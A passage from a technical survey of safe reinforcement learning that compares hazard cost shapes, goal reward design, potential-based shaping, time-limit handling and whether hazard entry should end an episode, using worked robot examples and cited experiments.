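| Limit of −1 instead of 0 | No violations, large loss of reward | No clear change |
| Approach cost | No violations, poor reward | Almost no violations, good reward |
| Signed change in distance, d_before − d_now | Violations remain | Violations remain |
| Cost of 1 for each step that brings the robot closer | No violations, very poor reward | Almost no violations, very poor reward |

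No policy can meet the negative limit, so CPO uses every update to reduce the cost, whatever happens to the reward. The negative limit has little further effect on PPO-Lagrangian, because its multiplier already can't fall when the limit is zero.

He and colleagues blame the failure of the signed change on its negative values, which make a limit of zero meaningless. In the two-route robot example, the undiscounted changes along each route add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, which is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. The route through the disc adds a cost of 1.6 on the way in and −0.8 on the way out, so its total is the same as that of the route that avoids the hazard.

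The last cost in the table is harsher than its description suggests. As printed, the formula also assigns a cost of 1 when the distance stays the same, so a robot that stands still incurs this cost on every step. This makes the collapse in reward unsurprising.

### A cost found by evolution

He and colleagues then automated the search. Each candidate was a tiny neural network with 41 parameters that turned the robot's hazard sensor readings into an extra, non-negative cost, which they added to the original one. They proceeded as follows:

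1. Create 50 random candidates.
2. Train a CPO agent and a PPO-Lagrangian agent with each candidate, on a task in which the Point robot must reach goals among hazards.
3. Keep the tenth of the candidates that led to the lowest original cost. If more than a tenth led to no violations, keep those with the highest reward.
4. Create the next generation by adding noise to the survivors' parameters or rescaling them, and return to step 2.

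No candidate in the first generation eliminated violations, but more and more did in later generations. The search took 54 hours on two graphics cards.

The winning cost also worked on tasks outside the search. With the Point robot, both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO reached zero violations when the robot had to push a box instead of reaching a goal, and when solid pillars replaced the hazards. Both also succeeded with the Car robot. Only PPO-Lagrangian succeeded with the four-legged Doggo, because CPO never learned the task. Rewards were lower than without the extra cost, as expected of agents that keep farther away.

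A map of the evolved cost shows that it penalizes the robot for positions just outside the hazard, so the search in effect added a safety margin. A hand-made cost with a tripled margin also eliminated violations, but the robot earned much more reward with the evolved cost. Part of that advantage may come from the selection rule, which picked the candidate with the highest reward among those without violations.

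Neither algorithm reduced the combined cost to its limit of zero. The algorithms' errors still made the agents overshoot, but the overshooting now happened in the margin, where it was harmless.

The paper describes the original cost inconsistently. It criticises indicator costs in the main text, but its appendix gives the hazard cost as max(0, R − d), the robot's depth inside the disc. The pillars do have an indicator cost of 1 per contact. If the appendix is right, the cost that failed in the hazard tasks already increased with depth. That would suggest that increasing the cost with depth doesn't help much at a limit of zero, and that the improvement came from penalising the robot before it entered.

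### A warning zone and a limit on the worst episodes

In *SAMBA*, Cowen-Rivers, Moens and colleagues (2020) built a warning zone into the cost. In their simplest task, an agent controls a pendulum that should stay out of a band of angles between 20 and 30 degrees. The agent incurs a cost anywhere in a wider zone from −25 to 75 degrees, which they call the hazard region, but only steps inside the narrow band count as violations.

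The paper's two descriptions of the cost contradict each other. In the main text, the cost is proportional to the distance from the centre of the unsafe band, so it would be zero at the centre. In the appendix, it is proportional to the distance from the edge of the wider zone, so it peaks at the centre of the band. The appendix must be right, since a cost that fell towards the centre would draw the agent into the band. The results also support the appendix's version, because methods with a low total cost generally spent few steps in the band.

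On that reading, the cost has already reached 90% of its peak when the pendulum enters the band, so most of the increase happens in the warning zone. The zone may also include the target. In the standard version of this task, an angle of zero means upright. If that holds here, a perfectly balanced pendulum incurs half the peak cost on every step, much as the two-route robot would incur a cost for reaching its goal inside the tripled disc.

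SAMBA limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of an episode's total cost, taken over the worst 1 − α of episodes for a level α between 0 and 1. The exact definition, for a random total cost Z, is

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

Suppose the two-route robot takes the short route on one trip in ten, at an indicator cost of 2, so the average cost is 0.2. With α = 0.8, the CVaR is the average over the worst fifth of trips. Half of those trips have a cost of 2 and half have a cost of 0, so the CVaR is 1. The formula gives the same value, since its minimum is at ν = 0, where it equals 0.2/0.2 = 1. At α = 0 the CVaR is the average over all trips, and as α approaches 1 the CVaR approaches the worst possible cost.

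The method of Cowen-Rivers and colleagues learns a model of the environment that estimates its own uncertainty, and trains the policy mostly on simulated episodes. It adds a bonus for exploring near familiar data, which tends to be safe. After training, they counted how many of 10,000 steps each policy spent in the unsafe region.

| Method | Pendulum | Double pendulum on a cart | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
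| PPO, ignoring safety | 3,600 | 5,500 | 1,600 |
| CPO | 4,700 | 1,100 | 1,900 |
| PPO with a safety constraint | 1,700 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Similar model and constraint, no exploration bonus | 1,700 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| SAMBA | 1,500 | 850 | 1,200 |

SAMBA had the fewest violations in each task, but it still spent between 8.5% and 15% of its steps in the unsafe region, even though it met its CVaR limit on the two harder tasks. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues note that such a limit doesn't forbid violations. A graded cost ties the limit even less closely to violations, because the limit applies to a total that includes cost from the warning zone, not to the number of steps in the unsafe region.

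The reduction in safety cost was much larger during training. On the pendulum, SAMBA accumulated about 10, compared with 65,000 for PPO with a safety constraint. Most of this reduction came from the model, since the similar method without the exploration bonus accumulated only 20. The cost had the same shape for every method, so the results don't show whether the warning zone helped.

### Two cars at the same distance

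All the costs so far depend on the agent's position or on how far it has just moved, which can be badly misleading when the agent has momentum.

A cost based on distance is the same for two cars 20 metres from the fallen tree, even if only one of them can stop in time. Suppose both brake at 8 metres per second squared. The car travelling at 5 metres per second needs 1.6 metres to stop, but the car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres, so it will crash.

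Adding a warning zone helps only if it is deep enough. With a 10-metre zone, the fast car incurs no cost until it is 10 metres from the tree, and even with full braking it then hits the tree at about 15.5 metres per second. A 25-metre zone gives just enough warning, but it also penalizes a driver who parks safely 10 metres from the tree. The approach cost has the opposite fault of ignoring distance. It is the closing speed multiplied by the length of a time step, so the fast car incurs the same cost at 500 metres as at 20.

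A better cost compares the distance with the distance needed to stop:

max(0, v²/(2b) − d)

Here v is the speed towards the hazard, b is the braking deceleration and d is the distance to the hazard's edge. The fast car incurs a cost of 25 − 20 = 5, and the slow one incurs none. At 30 metres the fast car would also incur none, because it could still stop. The cost is positive exactly when the car has left the viability kernel. This follows the advice of Massiani and colleagues to penalise the earliest state that makes failure certain.

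This formula works for a car on a straight road with known brakes. Most robots have no such formula, and researchers have tried several substitutes.

### A safety index with a speed term

Ma and colleagues use a safety index, a function from control theory that combines distance and closing speed:

φ = σ + d_min^n − d^n − k × (rate of change of d)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest distance the designer allows, and σ, n and k are positive numbers the designer chooses. When the agent approaches the obstacle, d has a negative rate of change, so the last term raises φ. If φ is positive, the next action must lower it by a set amount or bring it below zero. Otherwise, the action must keep it below zero.

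For the car, take n = 1, d_min = 0 and a negligible σ, which gives φ = kv − d. The constant k must be large enough that the driver always has an action that satisfies the rule. Full braking at 20 metres per second reduces v by 8 per second while d falls by 20 per second, so k must be at least 20/8 = 2.5 to keep φ from rising. With k = 2.5, φ at 20 metres from the tree is 30 for the fast car and −7.5 for the slow one, so the index distinguishes them. But the index is conservative, because a car travelling at 20 metres per second must start braking 50 metres from the tree, twice the distance it needs.

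The algorithm learns how each action changes the index on the next step, so it can penalise a dangerous action before the agent has had a collision. A second network sets a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state, so the constraint applies to each state rather than to an average over episodes.

On four Safety Gym tasks with the Point robot, the new method had some violations early in training, but its final policies had none. CPO and two Lagrangian methods, all with a limit of zero, kept having a few. The new method earned less reward than the methods that drove through hazards. In a simulated traffic junction, about 0.5% of steps still had a cost, which Ma and colleagues attribute to other cars hitting the agent's car after it had stopped.

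These results are encouraging for costs with a speed term, but Ma and colleagues changed both the form of the constraint and the learning algorithm. It is hard to know how much the speed term contributed without testing the same algorithm on distance alone. They also assume that the environment is deterministic and that every starting state has an allowed action.

### A penalty on what the policy would do nearby

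In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) grade the policy's choices instead of the robot's position. The designer writes rules that each pair a small area of states with an action to avoid there, such as driving forward when a wall is just ahead. The violation metric is the share of that area in which the policy would choose that action.

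Computing this share exactly for a neural network is too slow during training, so Marchesini and colleagues sample states from the area, feed them to the policy network and count the bad choices. If the policy would drive forward in 30 of 100 sampled states, the metric is 0.3, and they subtract it from the reward. The robot doesn't have to visit any of those states. When the robot has an accident that no rule covers, the algorithm adds a rule for the area around the state where it happened and the action that caused it.

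A robot that is close to a wall but would turn away receives no penalty, which avoids the main drawback of a wide margin. But the penalty depends on the policy as well as the state, so the reward changes as the agent learns, and theorems that assume a fixed reward don't directly apply.

In simulated navigation and standard benchmark tasks, agents trained with this penalty outperformed the safe-learning baselines and visited significantly fewer unsafe states. The designer has to know enough about the robot to write the rules. Each automatic rule also forbids only one action, even where several may be dangerous.

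### A cost built from a learned safe set

The most direct substitute for the stopping-distance formula is to learn the viability kernel. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* for a car that must swerve around an obstacle on a slippery road without skidding. Five professional drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs in a real car. A network trained on these runs learned a reachability value V, which estimates the worst future violation (a collision or a loss of stability) if the driver reacts as well as possible.

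The safety cost is V/ε, clipped to between 0 and 1, where ε is a number the designer chooses. The cost is zero as long as the car can still stay safe, rises once it can't, and reaches 1 when V equals ε. As the speed rises from 10 to 15 metres per second, the learned unsafe region extends farther in front of the obstacle, as the braking example suggests it should.

Jiang and colleagues compared this learned cost with one based only on the current violation, using the same learning algorithm for both. Neither policy hit the obstacle in any of the evaluated runs. The policy trained with the learned cost reached the target beyond the obstacle every time, while the other reached it in 70% of runs. In the other 30%, the car left the road, turned too far or didn't reach the target.

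This is one of the cleanest comparisons available, but its averages cover only ten random seeds. If each seed is one run, the difference is ten successes against seven, and three failures among twenty runs would all fall under the same cost by chance about 21% of the time. Both costs were graded, so the comparison tests the effect of looking ahead, not whether graded costs work better than indicators.

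### Putting the information in the state instead

Many graded costs are meant to help the agent notice danger earlier. A designer can also do this without changing the cost, by giving the agent information about danger as an extra input. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (ICLR 2025), Mani, Mai and colleagues train an agent to estimate from its own experience how close each state is to an unsafe one, and they give the policy this estimate along with its usual observations. They report better task performance and fewer violations during training.

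If the estimate of danger is an input to the agent instead of part of the cost, a mistake in the estimate doesn't change which policies are acceptable. When a graded cost wrongly penalizes a safe corridor, the best policy under that cost may avoid the corridor forever. When an input wrongly marks the corridor as dangerous, the agent can still learn from experience that going through it incurs no cost. The disadvantage is that the agent must have some unsafe experiences before it can make the estimate, whereas a designer can write a margin into the cost before training starts.

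### What current benchmarks charge

Benchmark designers have not settled on one shape. *CRAX* has eight tasks and uses several:

- In the Goal and Push tasks, the Point robot pays an indicator cost for touching solid obstacles and a graded cost for entering round hazards. *CRAX* calls the graded cost "proximity", but it is max(0, 1 − d/R), which is zero outside the hazard.
- In the Pathway task, a walking robot pays for stepping into hazards, in proportion to the square of that same quantity.
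- In the Height task, the cost grows as a humanoid rises above a ceiling.
- In the Reach and Lift tasks, the robot pays an indicator cost for each forbidden contact.

The budget is 25 in all of them, but a unit of cost means something different in each. Before any scaling, a foot that lands a fifth of the way into a hazard incurs a cost of 1 under an indicator cost, 0.2 under the graded cost and 0.04 under its square. A budget of 25 would allow 25, 125 or 625 such steps, respectively.

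This may explain why, on the easiest level, PPO met the budget in the Pathway and Height tasks while ignoring the cost, with totals of 15.0 and 20.2. The constraint had no effect there, so those tasks are of little use for evaluating safety methods. A graded cost doesn't always make the budget this easy to meet, however. In the Goal task, PPO's cost was 100.4.

Each task has three levels, which makes 24 settings. PPO-Lagrangian met the budget in 23 of them but had the best reward among safe methods in only 2. P3O met the budget in 17 and had the best safe reward in 8. FOCOPS, which limits how far each update can move the policy, met the budget in 20 and had the best safe reward in 6. The shape of the cost doesn't seem to explain where each method did well. For example, FOCOPS did poorly in both Lift and Pathway, which have very different costs but both involve walking.

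### The case for the plain indicator

Roy and colleagues make the strongest argument for the indicator, which is that people can understand the budget as a share of time spent in the hazard. A depth budget of 0.5 has no comparable meaning unless depth measures real harm. The designer of a graded cost must also choose a slope and a width, and AutoCost suggests that even experts find this hard.

An indicator cost also keeps the specification separate from the training method. If people want the robot to stay a metre away from the hazard, they can explicitly enlarge the region. An implicit margin added to the cost only to speed up learning may rule out routes they would have accepted, including every route to a goal near the hazard.

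These arguments are about how to state the requirement and judge the result, so they don't rule out training with a graded cost. He and colleagues trained their agents on the evolved cost but ranked candidates in the search by the original one. This seems a sensible default for a hazard with a sharp edge. When harm increases with depth, depth belongs in the requirement as well as in the training cost.

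It remains unclear whether a graded cost gives a better trade-off between reward and violations or only acts as a stricter limit. He and colleagues compared several shapes on one task, but mostly at a cost limit of zero, where a wider margin will reduce both violations and reward. A designer might get the same result from an indicator cost with a slightly larger radius.

An experiment could test this by training the same algorithm with each cost shape at several budgets, then scoring every policy by its return and its number of steps inside the true hazard. If the curves of return against hazard steps coincide, the shape is only another way of setting the budget. If a graded cost gives a higher return for the same number of hazard steps, it helps the agent learn. The task should end when the agent reaches the goal, unlike the Safety Gym tasks, which continue afterwards. The experiment should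 also include both a robot that can stop immediately and one that needs room to brake. The braking example suggests that costs based on distance alone would do worse for the second robot.

Such an experiment is now practical. In *CRAX*, a PPO run of 500 million steps on the Reach task takes 13 minutes on one H100 graphics card. Testing every combination of five shapes, six budgets and two robots with ten seeds each would take 600 runs, or about five and a half days at that speed.

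## What an absorbing goal with a single terminal reward does to the learned policy

Whether a robot cuts through a hazard depends on the hazard cost and on how much the robot gains by reaching the goal sooner. That gain comes from the goal's reward, so changing the reward also changes how large the hazard cost must be to keep the robot out, even if the hazard stays the same.

### How the goal changes the penalty

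With an absorbing goal worth +1, the two-route robot needed a penalty of 0.147 per hazard step to take the detour at a discount factor of 0.9, but only 0.019 at 0.99. When the discount factor γ is close to 1, each extra move reduces the discounted goal reward by about 1 − γ. The detour adds four moves and avoids two hazard steps, so the penalty per hazard step must exceed about 2(1 − γ), or 0.02 at γ = 0.99.

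With no discount and no step cost, the detour doesn't reduce the return, so any positive penalty is enough. But the robot then has no incentive to arrive soon. Adding a step cost restores that incentive. If the step cost is 0.1 for every move that doesn't reach the goal, the detour's total step cost is 0.4 higher than the short route's, and the penalty threshold is 0.2.

The threshold changes again if the goal resets, because a detour then takes time the robot could use to earn its next reward. Suppose the robot collects +1 on arrival, returns immediately to the start and repeats the trip. A 1,000-step episode has room for 250 short trips or 125 detours. With a penalty of p and no discount, the robot earns 250 − 500p from short trips and 125 from detours, so p must exceed 0.25 for detours to earn more.

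The table gives the penalty per hazard step above which the robot takes the detour. When the goal resets and rewards are discounted, the robot keeps making trips forever.

| How the goal pays | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing, +1 on arrival | 0.147 | 0.019 | Any above 0 |
| Absorbing, no goal reward, 0.1 lost per move before arrival | 0.147 | 0.194 | 0.2 |
| Resetting, +1 on each arrival | 0.257 | 0.251 | 0.25 |

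In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task, the goal resets each time the robot reaches it, so penalties tuned on this task may not suit an absorbing goal. In this example, at a discount factor of 0.99, the resetting goal needs a penalty 13 times as large. The same is true of budgets. If the goal resets, a robot that always takes the short route spends 500 steps per episode in the hazard, so a budget of 25 steps rules out nearly all of those trips. If the goal is absorbing, the robot spends only 2 steps in the hazard on that route, so the same budget has no effect.

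An absorbing goal with a single reward also limits how large the hazard penalty needs to be, because a detour can't reduce the discounted return by more than the goal reward. A penalty of 0.5 per hazard step makes the short route worth zero or less at any discount factor, so even a very long detour is better. There is no such limit with an undiscounted step cost. At 0.1 per move, a detour of 104 moves would be better than the short route only if the penalty were above 5 per hazard step.

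### Discounting favours gambles

Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, consider robots near traps such as steep slopes and staircases, where reaching the goal matters most and travel time comes second. They show that if each action has a cost and there is no discounting, the optimal plan is certain to reach the goal whenever such a plan exists. With discounting, the optimal plan may not be certain to reach the goal, whether the robot is given a cost for each step or a reward at the goal.

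The difference arises because discounting makes the cost of never arriving finite instead of infinite. At a cost of 1 per move and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent stuck in a trap forever loses only 10 in total. It therefore makes the same choice as under a discounted goal reward, preferring a 50% chance of arriving on the first move to certain arrival on the eighth.

Koenig and Liu interpret discounting as optimism in the face of uncertainty. The effect appears even without a trap. A route that takes either 1 move or 15, with equal probability, averages 8 moves, the same as the detour. With a goal reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the uncertain route is worth 0.61 and the detour 0.48.

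### Finding the first reward

When the only reward is for reaching the goal, a new agent has nothing to learn from until it gets there by chance. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the return for each action in each state. After each action, it shifts that action's estimate towards the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. If all estimates start at zero, the target of every update before the first arrival is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the estimates don't change and the robot keeps choosing at random.

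A robot that chooses actions at random can take a very long time to reach the goal. Suppose the goal is at the end of a corridor 20 moves long, and at each point one action moves the robot forward and the other sends it back to the start. The robot has to choose forward 20 times in a row, which takes about two million moves on average.

Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, prove that such problems become tractable if the designer either penalises each action or changes the initial estimates. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) summarises their earlier analysis of deterministic tasks. With a goal reward and estimates that start at zero, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states. With a penalty of 1 per step, the number of steps needed grows no faster than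 the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For the corridor, that product is about 800.

A step cost lowers the estimate of every action the agent tries, while untried actions stay at zero, so an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate keeps trying new ones. Initial estimates of 1 have the same effect with a goal reward, because the first update lowers an estimate towards 0.9.

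As the discussion of temporal logic showed, a fixed cost per step doesn't change how a discounting agent ranks policies. At a discount factor of 0.9, replacing a goal reward of 1 with a cost of 0.1 for each move before arrival lowers every policy's return by exactly 1. The step cost therefore helps exploration only because it makes an initial value estimate of zero optimistic.

This equivalence also explains a comparison of action gaps in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*. The action gap is how much better the best action is than the next best. In one environment, at a discount factor of 0.95, the gap was about 0.0024 with a goal reward of 1 and 0.0485 with a penalty of 1 per step. The gap was larger with the step penalty because of the scale of the reward. At that discount factor, the penalty is equivalent to a goal reward of 20, which would also make the gap about 20 times larger.

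A sparse reward slows learning more when the goal is harder to find. In the standard MountainCar test, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) examines whether returning the car to its start at random moments helps it explore. On the standard track, the car reliably found the goal without these resets, even when it was rewarded only for reaching the goal. On a track with a deeper valley, a penalty for each step removed the exploration problem, and random resets no longer helped.

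### Rewarding progress without changing the best policy

Shaping gives the agent feedback before it reaches the goal, but it can change which policy is optimal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle rider and rewarded it for driving towards a goal, without penalising it for driving away. Klassen (2016) recounts in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

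Klassen shows the problem on a short chain of states where each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a step forward and a step back give a total reward of 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent can get more reward by repeating these two steps than by reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell solved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer assigns each state a potential Φ, usually higher nearer the goal, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′

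F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The proof idea is that the potentials cancel along the path. Over two moves, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

After N moves, the discounted sum of the added rewards is γ^NΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). Every policy starts from the same s₀, so the second term can't affect how policies rank. The first term is zero if the path ends in a state with zero potential, and it approaches zero on an endless path if rewards are discounted and potentials are bounded. Ng and his co-authors also prove that no other kind of added reward preserves the best policy in every environment, apart from rescaling the original reward.

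The agent may still receive shaping rewards while going nowhere. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal and a robot stands still 2 units away. At γ = 0.9, it receives −1.8 + 2 = 0.2 on every step, for a discounted total of 2 over an endless episode. Every other policy also receives a total of 2 in shaping rewards from that start. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that individual moves in a loop can likewise earn shaping rewards, although no policy raises its return by looping.

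With discounting, a step cost is a special case of potential-based shaping. If the potential is 1 everywhere except at the goal, where it is 0, and γ = 0.9, the shaping term is −0.1 for each move before arrival and −1 on arrival. The −1 cancels the goal reward, leaving only the step cost. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for any potential, an agent that starts with the potentials as its estimates makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. Both of Koenig and Simmons's remedies are therefore equivalent to shaping.

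Leaving γ out of the formula brings back a bias toward the short route. Safety-Gymnasium leaves it out and rewards the robot by the previous distance to the goal minus the current distance, multiplied by a scale factor. The two-route robot starts 3.2 from the goal and gets 0.8 closer with each move on the short route. Suppose it gets 0.4 closer with each move on the detour and the scale factor is 1. Without discounting, both routes earn 3.2 for progress. At γ = 0.9, the short route earns 2.75 and the detour earns 2.28, which raises the threshold penalty from 0.147 to 0.423. With γ in the formula, both routes earn 3.2 after discounting, and the threshold stays at 0.147.

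Even shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged can lead an untrained agent into the hazard. If the potential is the negative of the distance to the goal, the robot's first move earns 1.04 if it heads straight for the disc and 0.68 if it starts the detour. The agent may therefore enter the hazard many times before finding the best policy. A potential based on the distance along paths that avoid the disc would guide the robot around it, but the designer would have to know or estimate the layout. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) obtains potentials from a model that interprets images and text. A poor estimate can slow learning, but it doesn't change the best policy as long as terminal states have zero potential.

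### Zero potential at the end

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows how potential-based shaping can change the learned policy when terminal states have nonzero potential. From a state with zero potential, an agent can enter one of two terminal states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. At γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 109 and 900, so the agent picks the state that gives no reward. If entering a hazard ends the episode, a hazard close to the goal could have a high potential and attract the agent in the same way.

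Even with a single goal, the goal's potential matters. If the two-route robot's goal has a potential of 1, arrival earns an extra 0.9, which is like raising the goal reward from 1 to 1.9. The threshold penalty rises in proportion, from 0.147 to 0.279. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains intuitively that each move subtracts the potential the previous move added, but no move follows the last one to subtract what it added.

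A drawback of zero potential, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out, is that all episodes that end without reaching the goal have the same return, however close they came. The paper's method gives up the guarantee to learn faster.

### Why running out of time is not arriving

Training software usually stops an episode after a fixed number of steps. If the algorithm treats that stop as absorption, it computes values as if no reward could have followed.

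Suppose training stops the two-route robot after six moves, and the algorithm treats the cutoff as an absorbing state. The detour then returns 0. With a penalty below 0.426 per hazard step, the robot takes the short route. Above that, no route returns more than staying put, so no penalty trains the robot to take the detour.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend bootstrapping, which means using the estimated value of the next state in place of the rewards the agent didn't get to see. The learning target becomes

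- r, if the environment itself ended the episode, and
- r + γV(s′) otherwise, including when time ran out.

After six moves of the detour, the robot is two moves from the goal, in a state worth 0.9. It can learn this value from episodes that start nearby. The detour then has the correct value, 0.9⁶ × 0.9 = 0.478.

Pardo and colleagues tested this on a simulated one-legged hopper. After training on episodes of only 200 steps, it could hop for at least a million. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements, especially on two simulated robots that often reached the time limit. It notes that researchers often don't document how they handle time limits.

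If the deadline is part of the task, the agent should know how much time remains, because a risky action can become optimal just before time runs out. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a car stuck in a queue nine slots from an exit, where reaching the exit gives the only reward. Staying in the queue moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a collision 10% of the time, which ends the episode. Suppose the car is one slot from the exit and stays in place if an overtaking attempt fails without a collision. With one move left, it should overtake. With two moves left, it should wait first, which gives a 90% chance of arriving, compared with 88% for overtaking first.

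The same distinction applies to shaping. Grześ requires zero potential wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit, which is right for a real deadline. If the limit is only a training device and the algorithm bootstraps, the last state should keep its potential. Shaping lowers that state's value by exactly its potential, so bootstrapping from the shaped value cancels the potential term left over from the shaping rewards.

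### Learning from failed attempts

Hindsight relabelling, which Andrychowicz and others introduced in 2017, provides a learning signal without shaping. The policy takes the goal as an input. Suppose a robot sets out for a gate and ends up beside a wall after five moves. The algorithm stores the episode with its original goal and adds a copy in which that spot beside the wall was the goal. In the copy, the robot succeeds with a discounted return of 0.9⁴ = 0.656. The robot gradually learns to reach many places, including the gate. The method requires an algorithm that can learn from stored experience and software that can calculate the reward for any substitute goal.

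The copies have to keep the original hazard cost, or a path through the hazard disc becomes an example of a good short route. They can also make risky actions look safe. Suppose a jump lands on a ledge one time in ten and otherwise ends in a fall. Only the successful jumps get the ledge as their substitute goal, so jumping always works in the copies with that goal. The agent needs enough real attempts at the ledge to correct this.

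Many newer methods learn how states relate in time. So and colleagues describe a large body of work that reaches goals by learning representations or by contrastive learning, in which a network learns to distinguish states that followed a given state from states that didn't. They object that this work ignores how the agent reaches the goal, which makes it hard to add a cost. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) uses contrastive learning to explore without any task reward. It instead rewards the agent more for heading towards states that are familiar from past experience but hard to reach from its current position.

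Designers also combine several reward signals. *GLST* (2026) trains robots to reach a series of goals, using a sparse task reward, a bonus for exploring new places, a constant penalty for each step and a penalty for collisions. The record of visited places resets at each goal, so a robot can still earn the bonus when it retraces its steps towards the next goal. In such a combination, the step penalty and the bonus also affect how large the collision penalty must be.

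### Agents that stay still

A hazard penalty combined with a sparse goal reward can teach an agent to stay still. Suppose that early in training, the two-route robot reaches the goal in one episode in 100, for a discounted reward of about 0.5, and spends five steps per episode in the hazard. With a penalty of p per hazard step, wandering is worth 0.005 − 5p and staying still is worth 0, so staying still is better whenever p is above 0.001. The penalty of 0.147 needed to make the detour the better route would probably stop the robot from exploring long before it found the detour.

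In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to find an invisible path across a grid to a goal worth 1. A step off the path resets the agent's position. They trained five kinds of network with memory, ten times each, and these succeeded in 14% to 20% of episodes. Then they added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. The best policy stayed the same because it never leaves the path, but the success rate of every network fell to zero. The agents kept moving at random among cells they had found to be safe until each 128-step episode ended.

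The penalty was tiny, since even an agent that left the path on every step would lose only 1. Malegaonkar and colleagues reversed the collapse by adding a bonus for visiting new states. Two kinds of bonus restored the two best networks to success rates of 55% to 59%, about what they reached with the same bonuses and no penalty. One bonus worked even though it added only 0.3 times as much reward per step as the penalty subtracted. In a second maze, where the agents lost reward on every move and had no comparable place to settle without losing reward, the penalty caused no such collapse.

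A penalty on every step doesn't always prevent the problem. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025), the agents lost 1 on every step until they reached the goal. They planned within a set of states they had learned to regard as safe, initially from recorded demonstrations. With too few demonstrations, the agents often failed to reach the goal, and each failure shrank the safe set until they expected every move to be unsafe and stayed at the start. One navigation task needed at least 125 demonstrations, but 25 were enough when the researchers discarded recent episodes with poor returns.

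Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* that large penalties can lead to an agent "refusing to move", but they state this as background and don't test it. The grid experiment shows that small penalties can also have this effect. A multiplier that starts near zero may avoid the problem because the agent can find the goal before the penalty grows, but the agent will enter the hazard more often early in training.

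Staying still can also be the best policy, as it is on the gusty detour when the penalty is above 47. A designer can tell the two cases apart by working out or demonstrating a careful route and scoring it with the training reward. If the route scores higher than staying still, the agent has failed to explore, and an exploration bonus or demonstrations may help. If it scores lower, the designer has to change the reward or the penalty.

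### Choosing between sparse and shaped goals

A sparse goal rewards the agent only for the outcome the designer wants, but the agent may never reach it even once. Shaping adds intermediate rewards to make that first success more likely. Potential-based shaping does this without changing which policy is optimal, so it seems to offer both advantages, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find that policy.

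In experiments by Malegaonkar and colleagues, what the shaping reward was for mattered more than how often the agent received it. A reward of 0.1 for progress along the hidden path raised one network's success rate from 16% to 75%. A small reward for re-entering known tiles lowered it to 7%, even though the best policy stayed the same.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a simulated humanoid robot learned only slightly faster with potential-based shaping than with ordinary shaping. But potential-based shaping was much less sensitive to the scale of the shaping terms, which made it easier to tune. This is useful near a hazard, because rescaling ordinary progress rewards also changes the penalty the designer needs.

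For an absorbing goal beyond a hazard, a reasonable default is a single goal reward, a discount factor close to 1, and a shaping potential that follows hazard-free paths and is zero at the goal. If the designer can't supply such a potential, hindsight relabelling is the natural alternative. No study described here compares the two on a task that ends at the goal. Such a comparison should measure hazard entries during training, final success, and how many runs end with an agent that stays still. The designer doesn't need a potential if relabelling does as well on all three measures, but shaping is worth the effort if relabelling reaches the same final policy only after many more hazard entries and those entries do real harm.

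## Whether entering the hazard should end the episode

Most designers would end a training episode when a robot drives off a cliff, since its trip is over, but a robot that drives through a puddle can keep going. For hazards in between, the designer has to choose whether to end the episode, and the choice can change the learned policy even if the goal reward and the penalty stay the same.

When an episode ends, the software usually stops giving the agent reward, which affects which policy is best, and moves it to a new starting state, which affects what experience it learns from. Some of the methods below stop the reward without moving the agent.

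### Termination as a penalty

In the two-route example, an absorbing disc makes the detour the better route even with no penalty for entering the disc, because the short route then ends after move 2 with a return of 0. The loss of the reward it could still have collected deters the robot. After move 2, the robot is two moves from the goal, so that reward is worth 0.9 at a discount factor of 0.9.

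This implicit penalty depends on how much reward the robot could still have earned, not on how much harm it does. A robot that enters a hazard twenty moves from the goal loses only 0.135. An agent that can no longer reach the goal loses nothing. An untrained agent that has never found the goal predicts no reward, so termination gives it no incentive to avoid the hazard.

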